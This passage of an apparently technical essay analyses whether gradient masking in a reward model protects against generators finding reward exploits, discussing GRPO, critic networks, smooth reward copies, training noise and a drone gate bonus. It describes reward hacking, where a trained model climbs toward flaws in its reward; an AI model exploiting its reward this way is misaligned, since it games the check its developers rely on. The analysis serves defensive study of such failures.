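The optimizer may also change. A team might add a rule-based term to the reward and switch to GRPO because the new term has no gradient. Or it could keep using gradients but take them from a different network. *Explicit Critic Guidance* trains a value network to predict scores, including those of an object detector that has no gradient, and the value network's own gradient can then steer image generation. Other teams may train smooth copies of the reward model, or use its scores to label data for new reward models. Either kind of model could have a gradient that leads to exploits the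 original gradient had masked.

Even ordinary pathwise training may contain enough randomness to defeat the masking. The ripples that stop an attack on a single output average out across a generator's varied outputs, so the generator would climb steadily toward the exploit at 2. A short test would therefore miss an exploit that the generator would reach in training. The random step in Tramèr and colleagues' attack had a similar effect, more than doubling the classifier's error rate. A developer who relies on masking therefore has to hold fixed the amount of noise, the batch size and the length of training, as well as the type of gradient.

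The objection does hold if all of these stay fixed and nobody uses the score to select outputs or train another model. The developer's findings then apply only to one training procedure, and they have to test again after any change to it. Protection is most dependable when part of the reward has no gradient at all, like the bonus for flying through a gate in the drone example. Pathwise training can't pursue an exploit of that bonus, but the bonus doesn't affect the generator either, so the developer could delete it and get the same result. The bonus would still be useful for choosing among finished outputs, but its exploits would then matter again.
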